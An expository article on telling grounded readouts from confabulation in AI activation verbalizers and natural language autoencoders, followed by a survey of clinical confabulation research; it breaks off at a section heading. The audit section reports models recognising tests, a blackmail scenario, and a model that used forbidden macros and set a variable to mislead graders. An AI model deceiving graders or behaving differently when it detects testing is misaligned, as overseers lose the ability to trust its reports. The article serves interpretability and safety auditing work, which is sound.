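# Telling grounded readouts from confabulation in AI activation verbalizers

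## What is an activation verbalizer, and when is its report grounded?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes part of another language model's internal state as input and writes about it in ordinary sentences. Researchers want such a tool because the internal state consists of numbers that people can't read directly, and because a model's written output can omit things that shaped it. But language models write fluently even when they lack the information to support what they write. Some of a verbalizer's sentences report the state it received, others are made up, and readers can't tell which are which from the prose alone.

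Researchers call a verbalizer's inventions confabulation, a clinical word for a false statement that someone makes without intending to deceive or realizing it is false. Some patients with memory disorders, for example, sincerely recount events that never happened. Clinicians and memory researchers have tests for confabulation, and some may be worth rebuilding for machines. Whether they are depends on how verbalizers work and on what we mean by calling one of their sentences right, which could be either of two separate things.

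### The numbers inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. At every layer an attention step (MSA below) brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (MLP) works on the result. Both steps add their output to the numbers already there. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

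$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}.$$

Researchers call the running total $h$ the residual stream because each layer adds to it. An activation is the value of $h$ at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

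An activation from a middle layer therefore holds partly processed information about the token itself, the text before it, and what the model is about to write. Researchers could read some of this information before verbalizers existed. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests an activation for one property, but someone has to choose the property beforehand and collect labelled examples. The logit lens applies the model's final step to a middle-layer activation and produces a ranking of single tokens. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a weighted sum of learned features, and a person or another model must then work out what each feature represents. A verbalizer describes the activation directly in sentences.

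### Patching an activation into a prompt

Two methods from early 2024 needed no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) runs a model on one text and copies out an activation. It then runs the model on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the activation at X with the copied one. The model then continues the prompt with the copied activation in place. The second run doesn't include the original text, so anything the model gets right about that text must come from the activation or from the model's general knowledge.

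Their best-known example follows the phrase "Alexander the Great" through the model's layers. Activations from the phrase's last token first produce text about Great Britain, then about the Great Depression, and only in later layers about Alexander. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually resolving which entity the phrase names. But an early activation might hold little more than the word "Great", which the second run might complete with a famous phrase that fits. They acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information, so a successful readout does not prove that the activation stored all the information in the readout.

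Chen and colleagues independently developed much the same procedure. Their prompt contains a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message, and they replace the placeholder with the activation. In their main set-up, with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they fill five placeholders with the same activation at the third layer. They tested the procedure on a text game in which objects change state, asking the model to choose between two possible states of an object from the object's activation. The readouts recovered 60 to 80 per cent of this information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

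They also ran into the problem of invention, and proposed a measure for it. Suppose the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may hold that whole thought, or it may hold only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from the model's habit of finishing sentences. So they compute the probability of each word $t_i$ twice, with the activation $h$ in place and without it, keeping the prompt $I$ and the words already written the same:

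$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

A high score means the word depended on the activation. A low score is harder to interpret. Even if the activation held something about tourists, the phrase could score low because the words "Mount Everest" already make the phrase likely.

### Training on known answers

Reading a middle-layer activation in place of a word is well outside a language model's ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer for this task, as the remedy. Pan and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They give the model under study, called the target model, a control prompt that sets a known attribute, such as an instruction to act like a pirate. They record the activations, have another language model write questions and answers about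 the attribute, and fine-tune the verbalizer to produce those answers when it receives the activations.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) applies the recipe beyond the narrow settings where others had used it, such as describing a model's beliefs about a user. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers any question a researcher asks about an activation. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the training data has three parts. The first is Pan and colleagues' questions about control prompts. The second turns seven existing classification tasks into yes/no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. In the third, the oracle gets an activation from the middle of a text and must predict the words before or after it, which requires no labels and so scales to any amount of text. The method adds each activation to the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token,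 and the prompt identifies the layer the activation came from.

One test uses a target model that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it gives hints for a secret word without stating it. The experimenters took the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" *Activation Oracles* reports that the best oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks of this kind, although they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

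All of this training is limited because the correct answers come from the text, which is what the researchers know. An oracle gets the full reward for an answer that fits the control prompt, whether it read that answer from the activation or guessed it from the wording of the question. Varied training data makes blind guessing a poor strategy on average, but a correct guess still earns the reward.

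### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no known answers. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed form is English prose. The system uses three copies of one language model: a frozen target model, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation.

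A single pass goes like this. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation $h$ at one chosen layer, about two-thirds of the way up in most of their Claude experiments, and rescale it to length one. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with a special token marking the vector's place. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's usual numbers. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads $z$ without seeing $h$ or the original text, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its last activation into a guess at $h$. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the original, averaged over activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write:

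$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. To make the number readable, the paper compares it with the error from answering every time with the average activation $\bar h$, and calls the result the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

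An FVE of 0 is no better than predicting the average, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what predicting the average would give.

Training from scratch fails because the untrained verbalizer writes nonsense about activations, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for a short analysis of the text up to there. Opus must name the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. This typically brings FVE to 0.3–0.4. Opus sees the text but never the activation, so the verbalizer first learns to imitate informed commentary on a text, which is relevant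 to why it later makes things up.

Reinforcement learning follows. Because the description consists of separate words sampled one after another, the reconstruction error cannot correct the verbalizer by the ordinary route of passing a gradient back through the text. Instead each description earns a reward, in its basic form

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate descriptions for each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same descriptions. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of training on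 sixteen H100s raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The loss does not require sentences to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into garble while FVE kept rising. A false sentence can lower the loss as much as a true one if it helps the reconstructor, and a sentence that the reconstructor ignores raises the loss very little. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate do seem to work mostly through the ordinary meaning of their words, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowers FVE only slightly. This rules out a private code on any large scale, but it doesn't show whether a given sentence is true.

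In one example from the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ran the NLA on the line break that follows, before the model had written anything. The readout begins with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and later includes the phrase "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". Opus then ended its line with "rabbit". The readout also presents "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as a line from the text, but the text contained no such line.

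### True of the text, grounded, privileged

That readout mixes claims about the text with a claim about the target model. Anyone can check the verse form and the white jacket against the text, and only the verse form is correct. The text contains no rabbit yet, so the mention of a rabbit can only be right as a claim about the target model.

A claim is true of the text if it matches the text the target model was processing. Researchers usually judge claims by this standard because they have the text but not the truth about the activation. A claim is grounded if the verbalizer makes it because of what the activation contains, so that the claim would change if that content changed. A claim can have either property without the other.

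| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| True of the text | A passage concerns Korean royal records, and the readout gives that as its topic. | The verbalizer picks up only the topic, names a king at a guess, and the passage happens to mention him. |
| False of the text | A user writes in English, and the readout describes a native Russian speaker, which is how the target model represents the user. | The readout of the carrot couplet quotes a line about a white jacket. |

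The Korean topic is a fairly safe case of grounding. An NLA's prompt is the same every time, so only the activation can have led the verbalizer to Korea. The king is a lucky guess. That example is invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe readouts that name a particular king whom the text never mentions. When such a name happens to be right, it will pass a check against the text, but the verbalizer might well produce the same name from the activation of a similar passage about a different king.

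The Russian speaker example comes from a real case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and readouts from one such conversation repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Nothing in the prompt established that. The readouts mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the readouts mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The readouts were wrong when judged against the text, but as reports of what the target model had represented, they were about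 as well supported as anything in the paper.

The white jacket line probably belongs in the last cell, but nobody has shown that it does. The readout presents it as a sign of a casual, silly writing exercise, and the activation may contain something like that. A quotation can be invented even when the theme it illustrates is grounded, so it makes sense to judge grounding for each claim rather than for the whole readout.

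Even a single claim can be true and depend on the activation without being grounded. Anthropic's summary describes a hypothetical target model that has picked up various cues about a user but never combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics might combine them itself. Its answer might be true, and it would depend on the activation, since different cues would produce a different answer. But the activation contains the cues but not the conclusion, so "the user is Irish" is ungrounded as a report of what the target model represents, even though the oracle reasoned well.

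Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a related worry about whose knowledge a verbalizer's answer reflects. Suppose the target model reads a sentence about someone called Alice, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country Alice is from. The activation may contain the target model's knowledge of Alice's country, or it may contain little beyond her name, in which case the verbalizer fills in the country from its own knowledge. The answer conveys privileged information only in the first case. Li and colleagues define privileged information as information one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting it.

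Many grounded claims are not privileged. For example, a reader can learn that a passage concerns Korean history from the passage itself. Information is also not privileged if ordinary prompting can elicit it from the target model. This was possible in one of the four auditing tasks for activation oracles, and the oracles did not perform best on that task. Privileged claims are the ones that justify using a verbalizer, but a reader cannot check them by rereading the text.

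### Verbalizers in safety audits

Anthropic already relies on such readouts when it audits models before release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes their use in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where one concern was whether the models behaved well only because they recognised a test. In a test of destructive behaviour during coding, readouts indicated such recognition in 16 per cent of cases, though the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1 per cent on ordinary conversations from users who had opted in to training. In one blackmail scenario, the readout included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

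No transcript can confirm a sentence like that, or the readouts in a case from the Mythos Preview audit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it had not. Readouts described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. If grounded, they are direct evidence of deceptive reasoning that the model never wrote down, but the verbalizer may instead have supplied a motive that many human readers would also have guessed. Anthropic looks for themes that recur over many tokens and seeks support from other methods before trusting a finding.

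In a controlled test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes, then had an automated auditor look for the motive without access to the training data behind it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, compared with fewer than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. That is far from dependable, but the difference suggests that the NLA's readouts carried information that the other tools did not supply.

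Researchers have growing reason to use verbalizers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude models misbehaved, and its findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A verbalizer can describe this in plain sentences, but the description is useful only if it is grounded.

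## How do clinicians define and sort confabulation?

Clinicians have faced the human version of this problem since the 1880s, when the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who believed false statements they made about their lives, which he called pseudo-reminiscences. Many of his patients drank heavily and ate badly, and doctors now know that a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) can cause their memory disorder, now called Korsakoff's syndrome. The syndrome can leave the rest of the mind surprisingly intact. Kopelman (2002), in *Disorders of memory*, quotes Korsakoff's remark that his patients "reason about everything perfectly well".

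Later psychiatrists preferred the word confabulation and began to sort it into types. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished momentary confabulations, brief false answers that seemed to cover an embarrassing gap in memory, from fantastic ones, which went far beyond what was needed to fill a gap. Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, counted the word among psychiatric terms "widely employed, poorly defined and variously interpreted". El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020), in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, still found no consensus on its definition, types or causes.

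### Narrow and broad definitions

Most clinical definitions of confabulation start from memory. *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) collects several. Berlyne's requires a falsified memory in someone who is fully conscious and has amnesia with a physical cause. The psychologist George Talland excluded deliberate falsehood, random guesses and most delusions. The neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba defines confabulation more broadly, as statements and actions that unintentionally clash with the patient's history, background, or present and future situation. Under his definition, a patient can confabulate about the future as well as the past.

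The philosopher William Hirstein listed seven questions on which definitions differ, such as whether a confabulation must involve a faulty memory, answer a question, fill a gap, or be in words. He found three concepts of confabulation, depending on which answers one treats as essential. The mnemonic concept concerns false memories, and the linguistic concept concerns false narratives. The epistemic concept covers any ill-grounded claim (one poorly supported by evidence) that a person fails to question.

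The choice of definition determines which patients count as confabulating. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, and describe a visitor who isn't there. Others deny that a paralysed limb is paralysed. The epistemic concept includes these patients, but the mnemonic concept doesn't, because their memories may be fine. The epistemic concept would presumably also include a true claim made without good reason. Because it doesn't depend on memory, it is the easiest of the three to apply to a system with no personal past, but almost all the clinical measurements concern memory.

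### Lies, delusions and lapses of memory

Moscovitch (1995), in *Confabulation*, calls confabulation "honest lying", and his interview with a patient called HW shows why. HW was 61 and had extensive frontal-lobe damage after a haemorrhage near the anterior communicating artery, at the base of the brain. He said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32, and he laughed at the combination. Asked how he had managed it, he explained that he and his wife had adopted them. When the interviewer told him that according to his records he had been married for more than thirty years, HW agreed that this was very strange, but he still believed it had been about four months.

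Unlike a liar, HW did not intend to deceive. Nobody can observe intent, so clinicians infer its absence from behaviour. HW gained nothing from his story and made no effort to keep it consistent. Patients who act on their false statements give better evidence of sincerity. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, a patient in Schnider's clinic, who repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she believed she worked there and had patients to see.

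Bonhoeffer's idea of embarrassment blurs the line, since someone who covers a gap to save face is at least partly managing an impression. Moscovitch replies that this fits only some statements. He calls HW's claim that he had been married for four months a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a question. HW's claim that his children were adopted is a secondary confabulation, which he produced to reconcile the first answer with having grown-up children. A wish to cover up might explain the second claim, but not why he said four months.

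To tell confabulation from delusion, clinicians look at how the false claims fit together and how the patient defends them. Moscovitch contrasts some psychiatric patients, who fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, with confabulating patients, who are indifferent and whose stories have no single theme. When confronted with the truth, a confabulating patient may keep to the story or drop it at once, without seeming to care much either way. But Moscovitch also found that this indifference disappears when patients are trying to act on a confabulation, and they can then be very hard to deflect. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, associates confabulation with false memories and delusion with false beliefs, but notes that research has not settled the matter and that the two may lie on one spectrum.

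Ordinary forgetting produces an omission, while confabulation produces a false answer. The same patient can do both, and according to Moscovitch, the most common error among confabulating patients is to give no answer at all. Amnesia isn't sufficient for confabulation, since many patients stop confabulating while their amnesia remains severe. Healthy people also make some false statements when their memories are weak. Berrios has suggested that the tendency to make inexact statements about oneself and the world varies across the whole population, in which case clinicians are setting a cutoff on a continuum.

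### Provoked and spontaneous, momentary and fantastic

The most widely used division is Michael Kopelman's 1987 distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. Provoked confabulations occur when someone questions or tests the patient, and Kopelman compared them to the errors healthy people make when recalling something after a long delay. Spontaneous confabulations are rarer, and he attributed them to frontal-lobe damage combined with amnesia.

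A Korsakoff patient known as C produced a provoked confabulation when he was asked what Marilyn Monroe's father did and answered that the man had been a chauffeur. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a spontaneous confabulation by a patient called MB. During a testing session, MB said he was looking forward to finishing because he had to go to the general store for new clothes. He then tried to leave his hospital room, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs.

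It can be hard to know that nothing prompted a statement. One of Talland's patients noticed a seascape on the examiner's wall and launched into an extravagant account of his life as a sailor. No one had asked him anything, but the painting had clearly prompted him. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, complains that authors also use "spontaneous" for confabulations that are fantastic, sustained or grandiose, assuming that these are a more severe form of the provoked kind.

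How strange a statement is and how it arises are separate matters. MB's account of the shopping trip was spontaneous but ordinary. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes a fantastic case, in a 34-year-old man whose brain had been starved of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he told staff about his missions as a spy. He also said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden the day before and tried to kill him.

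Berlyne thought that momentary confabulations were real memories displaced in time, and some are. C, for example, said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but he had married long before and had since separated from his wife. Moscovitch argues that displacement cannot explain every confabulation, because fantastic ones include pure inventions. Many cases fall between displaced memory and invention. HW, for instance, once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after they had talked about a friend of HW's who was one.

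Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) sort confabulations by content instead. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, they classified the false answers of 13 patients. The largest class, at 37 per cent, was habits reported as particular events, such as a patient saying that he went to work yesterday because he used to go every day. For questions about public affairs, this class also includes well-known events given in place of the right one. True events in the wrong time or place made up 19 per cent. Another 18 per cent were plausible memories with no recognisable source in the patient's life, and 18 per cent were confusions between related events or family members. Bizarre answers were very rare, so the spy example is not typical of confabulation.

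### Do the forms come apart?

The neurologist Armin Schnider proposed four forms of confabulation. Intrusions are wrong words that a patient adds when recalling a list. Momentary confabulations are false statements in answer to questions or in conversation. Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality and make no sense. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulations act on them at least occasionally, and are also confused about the date, the place or their situation. One man in Geneva believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both regularly visited him in hospital.

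In 2011, Lorente-Rovira and colleagues saw no evidence for this scheme. A year later, Nahum and colleagues, including Schnider, tested it on 29 patients with severe amnesia. They counted intrusions in a standard word-list test and momentary confabulations with Dalla Barba's questionnaire. They used staff observations to class ten patients as behaviourally spontaneous confabulators.

Intrusions seem to be a separate phenomenon. They barely correlated with false answers to the questionnaire (*r* = 0.22, not statistically significant), and they did not distinguish the patients who acted on their confabulations from the rest. The researchers also found a double dissociation, meaning that some patients had many intrusions and few false answers, while others showed the reverse. The man with the spy stories gave 21 confabulated answers, more than anyone else, but added only one wrong word to the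 list. A young man with a head injury added seven words and gave one confabulated answer. If intrusions were a mild version of the same disorder, the man with the spy stories should have had many of them. Nahum and colleagues conclude that "provoked confabulation" has little value as a term, because it covers both intrusions and false answers.

The evidence for the other divisions is weaker. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave about ten false answers on average, against five for the others. But the researchers had partly defined the first group by disorientation, and the difference was no longer significant when they removed the questions about time and place. Individual cases suggest some independence between acting on false ideas and giving false answers. One patient acted on false ideas but gave only one confabulated answer, while another gave seven and never acted on them.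 Only one patient showed fantastic confabulation. Schnider's group has better evidence, from memory tasks, that acting on false ideas has its own mechanism.

Dalla Barba and La Corte raise a different objection to the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation, which is that a number of confabulations don't properly fit either term. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether the distinction helps to identify the underlying disease or predict its course. They seem to prefer a division by Metcalf and colleagues that makes no claim about mechanisms. It separates confabulations that occur in natural settings, such as a hospital ward, whether prompted or not, from those that appear only in tests.

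### The Confabulation Battery

Researchers measure confabulated answers mainly with Dalla Barba's 1993 Confabulation Battery. It has 165 questions, fifteen of each of eleven types. Some draw on episodic memory (memory for particular events in one's own life) and others on semantic memory (general knowledge).

| Type of question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Personal semantic memory | Facts about oneself, such as age, address and number of children |
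| Episodic memory | Particular events in the patient's life |
| Orientation in time and place | The current year, season, month, day and hour, and where the patient is |
| Linguistic semantic memory | Definitions of words, from a standard intelligence test |
| Recent general knowledge | People and events in the news over the last ten years |
| Contemporary general knowledge | 1940 to 1990: "What happened in Paris in May 1968?" |
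| Historical general knowledge | Before 1900: "What happened in 1789?" |
| Semantic plans | The public future, such as the next important medical breakthrough |
| Episodic plans | The personal future: "What are you going to do tomorrow?" |
| "I don't know", semantic | "What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?" |
| "I don't know", episodic | "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" |

Raters mark each answer as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation. The size of the error separates wrong answers from confabulations. An answer about the date or time is a confabulation if it misses by more than five years, one season, two months, ten days for the day of the month, three days for the day of the week, or four hours. C, examined one August in the early 2000s, gave the month as December and the year as 1976, both well outside these limits. For most other questions, raters judge whether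 the discrepancy is minor or major. For questions about the future, they ask whether the answer contradicts the patient's present situation, as when a man in hospital and in a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day.

Dalla Barba and colleagues call this boundary arbitrary, though their four raters agreed on every answer. The boundary also doesn't depend on how the patient arrived at the answer, so raters label a small invented detail "wrong" and a large but honest mistake a "confabulation".

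In the two "I don't know" sets, by contrast, "I don't know" is the correct answer, because hardly anyone knows what Monroe's father did or can recall an arbitrary day decades ago. A patient who gives a definite answer has failed to hold back when there was almost certainly nothing to retrieve, and the examiner can score this without consulting a relative. The test also needs answerable questions, because a patient who replied "I don't know" to everything would get full marks on these thirty items even if they remembered nothing.

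Confabulating patients do fairly well on "I don't know" questions. The 13 patients studied by Dalla Barba and colleagues did about as well on these as on questions about basic personal facts, and worse on every other type, although they still gave fewer correct answers than healthy people of the same age. In Geneva, patients confabulated so rarely on these questions that Nahum and colleagues did not analyse those answers separately.

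The Geneva group also tried a purer version, which mixed fifteen questions about real items, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", with fifteen about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" Only 5 of 25 patients explained any of the invented items. Seven of the patients who acted on their confabulations took this questionnaire, and four of them invented nothing, so a patient can be certain of a confabulation and still admit to not recognizing a made-up name.

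Nahum and colleagues still saw some support for Bonhoeffer's gap-filling idea, because patients who explained more invented items also gave more confabulated answers on the battery (*r* = 0.69). That correlation depends heavily on the man with the spy stories, who had the highest score on both. It falls to about 0.30 when he is left out of the published patient-by-patient figures. The researchers add that even a real link wouldn't show whether patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment or do it automatically, the way the brain fills in the eye's blind spot.

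### Scores from individual patients

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) gives battery scores for C and for an earlier Korsakoff patient, AB, who also had cancer. For comparison, it includes scores for D and E, two brain-damaged patients whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating, and the average for two healthy people.

| Confabulation score | Episodic | Personal semantic | Orientation | General semantic | "I don't know", episodic | "I don't know", semantic |
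|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| AB | 15.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| D (temporal damage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E (frontal damage) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Healthy average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

AB's episodic score of 15.3 cannot be a count out of fifteen questions, so the scores are safer to compare with one another than to read as counts. Both Korsakoff patients scored highest on episodic memory, where D, E and the healthy pair scored zero. C, for instance, told his doctors that his brother had moved abroad and that they had not met in ages, although the brother came to the hospital every week.

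The "I don't know" scores are less clear-cut. The healthy pair scored above zero on both sets, and on the semantic set they scored higher than either Korsakoff patient. The episodic set distinguished patients from healthy people better, with C at 5 and AB at 7.5 against 2 for the healthy pair. But E, who was classed as non-confabulating, also scored 5 and matched C on personal facts. Healthy people did better than Kopelman's pair in another study, where Dalla Barba and colleagues recorded only sporadic confabulations among 13 volunteers. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether the scoring differed or Kopelman's pair were readier to guess. Either way, one answer to an "I don't know" question is weak evidence that someone confabulates, and scores should be compared with those of healthy people who took the same version.

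The pattern is sharper in a patient called TA, who developed lasting amnesia with confabulation after an aneurysm burst. In *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, La Corte, George and colleagues (2011) report that TA confabulated about past events, the current time and place, and TA's own future. They observed no confabulations when they asked about general knowledge, including what the public future might hold.

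Patients in larger groups also confabulate most about personal events. Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) found in *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* that their 42 patients confabulated more than healthy people overall, and most about episodes in their own lives. Of the 19 Geneva patients who took the battery, 18 confabulated on its episodic part and only 5 on its semantic part, so a test with only general-knowledge questions would have missed most of them.

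### Establishing the facts

Since most confabulations are plausible, a listener who doesn't know the patient usually cannot spot them. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who told a radiologist why he was waiting for a brain scan. He said he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

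A doctor asked two women how their illness had begun. One recalled a sore throat so bad that she couldn't swallow or go to school, and said that her mother had called the doctor. The other recalled waking with a severe headache, vomiting, and being unable to keep her eyes open. Both answers are fluent and specific, and neither woman expressed doubt, so telling which one is confabulated requires knowing the patients' ages and diagnoses. The first woman was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome. The second was 33 and was describing the onset of meningitis, which typically causes those symptoms.

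Clinicians therefore check what a patient says against information from other sources. An answer to an episodic question on the battery counts as correct when it matches information from relatives. Medical records gave the length of HW's marriage. The patient's surroundings can be enough, as with the man in the wheelchair. Spontaneous confabulations are hard to capture with a questionnaire, so clinicians collect them from the case history or ask nurses and doctors to rate how often they occur, as El Haj and a colleague did with Alzheimer's patients. All these sources are better suited to checking facts that somebody else could have witnessed. A relative can easily confirm that a brother visited every week, but can hardly say what the patient was thinking at the time.

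Clinicians also interview patients more than once and look for contradictions. HW said in one interview that he did not particularly remember his wedding, but in others he described it in some detail. A contradiction shows that at least one account is wrong, though not which one. Pressing the patient about it may only produce secondary confabulations like the adopted children.

Patients do not confabulate at random, so a story that comes back unchanged a year later may still be false. Dalla Barba and colleagues repeated the whole battery with their 13 patients after about a year. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a patient had confabulated in answer to a question, there was a 45 per cent chance of another confabulation when the question was repeated, and 73 per cent of those repeats had the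 same type of content. In an earlier Korsakoff patient, the woman with the sore throat, the figures were 91 and 78 per cent.

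## Which memory tasks expose confabulation, and what do they say about its cause?

In a laboratory memory test, the examiner chooses what the patient sees, so can check the answers without asking a relative. Errors are easy to count but harder to interpret, because healthy people also misremember words and pictures, and amnesic patients misremember more of them whether or not they confabulate. A test for confabulation has to detect errors that confabulating patients make and that equally amnesic patients who don't confabulate mostly avoid.

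Researchers have also used these tests to argue about what causes confabulation. Marcia Johnson proposed that people who confabulate misjudge where their memories came from. Armin Schnider thinks they fail to suppress memories irrelevant to the present. Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa think they search their memory poorly and check the results poorly.

### Hits, false alarms and readiness to say yes

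Many of these tasks are recognition tests. A person studies some items, then sees them mixed with new ones and says whether each one is old. The hit rate $H$ is the share of old items the person calls old, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of new items the person calls old.

Neither rate means much alone. Someone who says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate and may remember nothing. Signal detection theory therefore describes performance with two other numbers. It assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, that old items feel more familiar on average, and that people say yes when the feeling passes some threshold. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for old and new items, then

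$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells old items from new ones. The criterion, $c$, measures how much familiarity the person demands before saying yes, and a negative $c$ means they say yes readily.

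Suppose three people take a test with 100 old words and 100 new ones.

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Carla | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

Ben makes nearly twice as many false alarms as Anna, but he tells old words from new ones just as well. He is only more willing to say yes, and if he became more cautious he would lose some hits along with the false alarms. Carla is as willing to say yes as Ben, but her sensitivity is half of his, and more caution wouldn't raise it. A confabulating patient who makes many false alarms could resemble either of them. Patients should have a low criterion if they accept whatever comes to mind, and low sensitivity if two sorts of memory feel the same to them.

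### False memories from word lists

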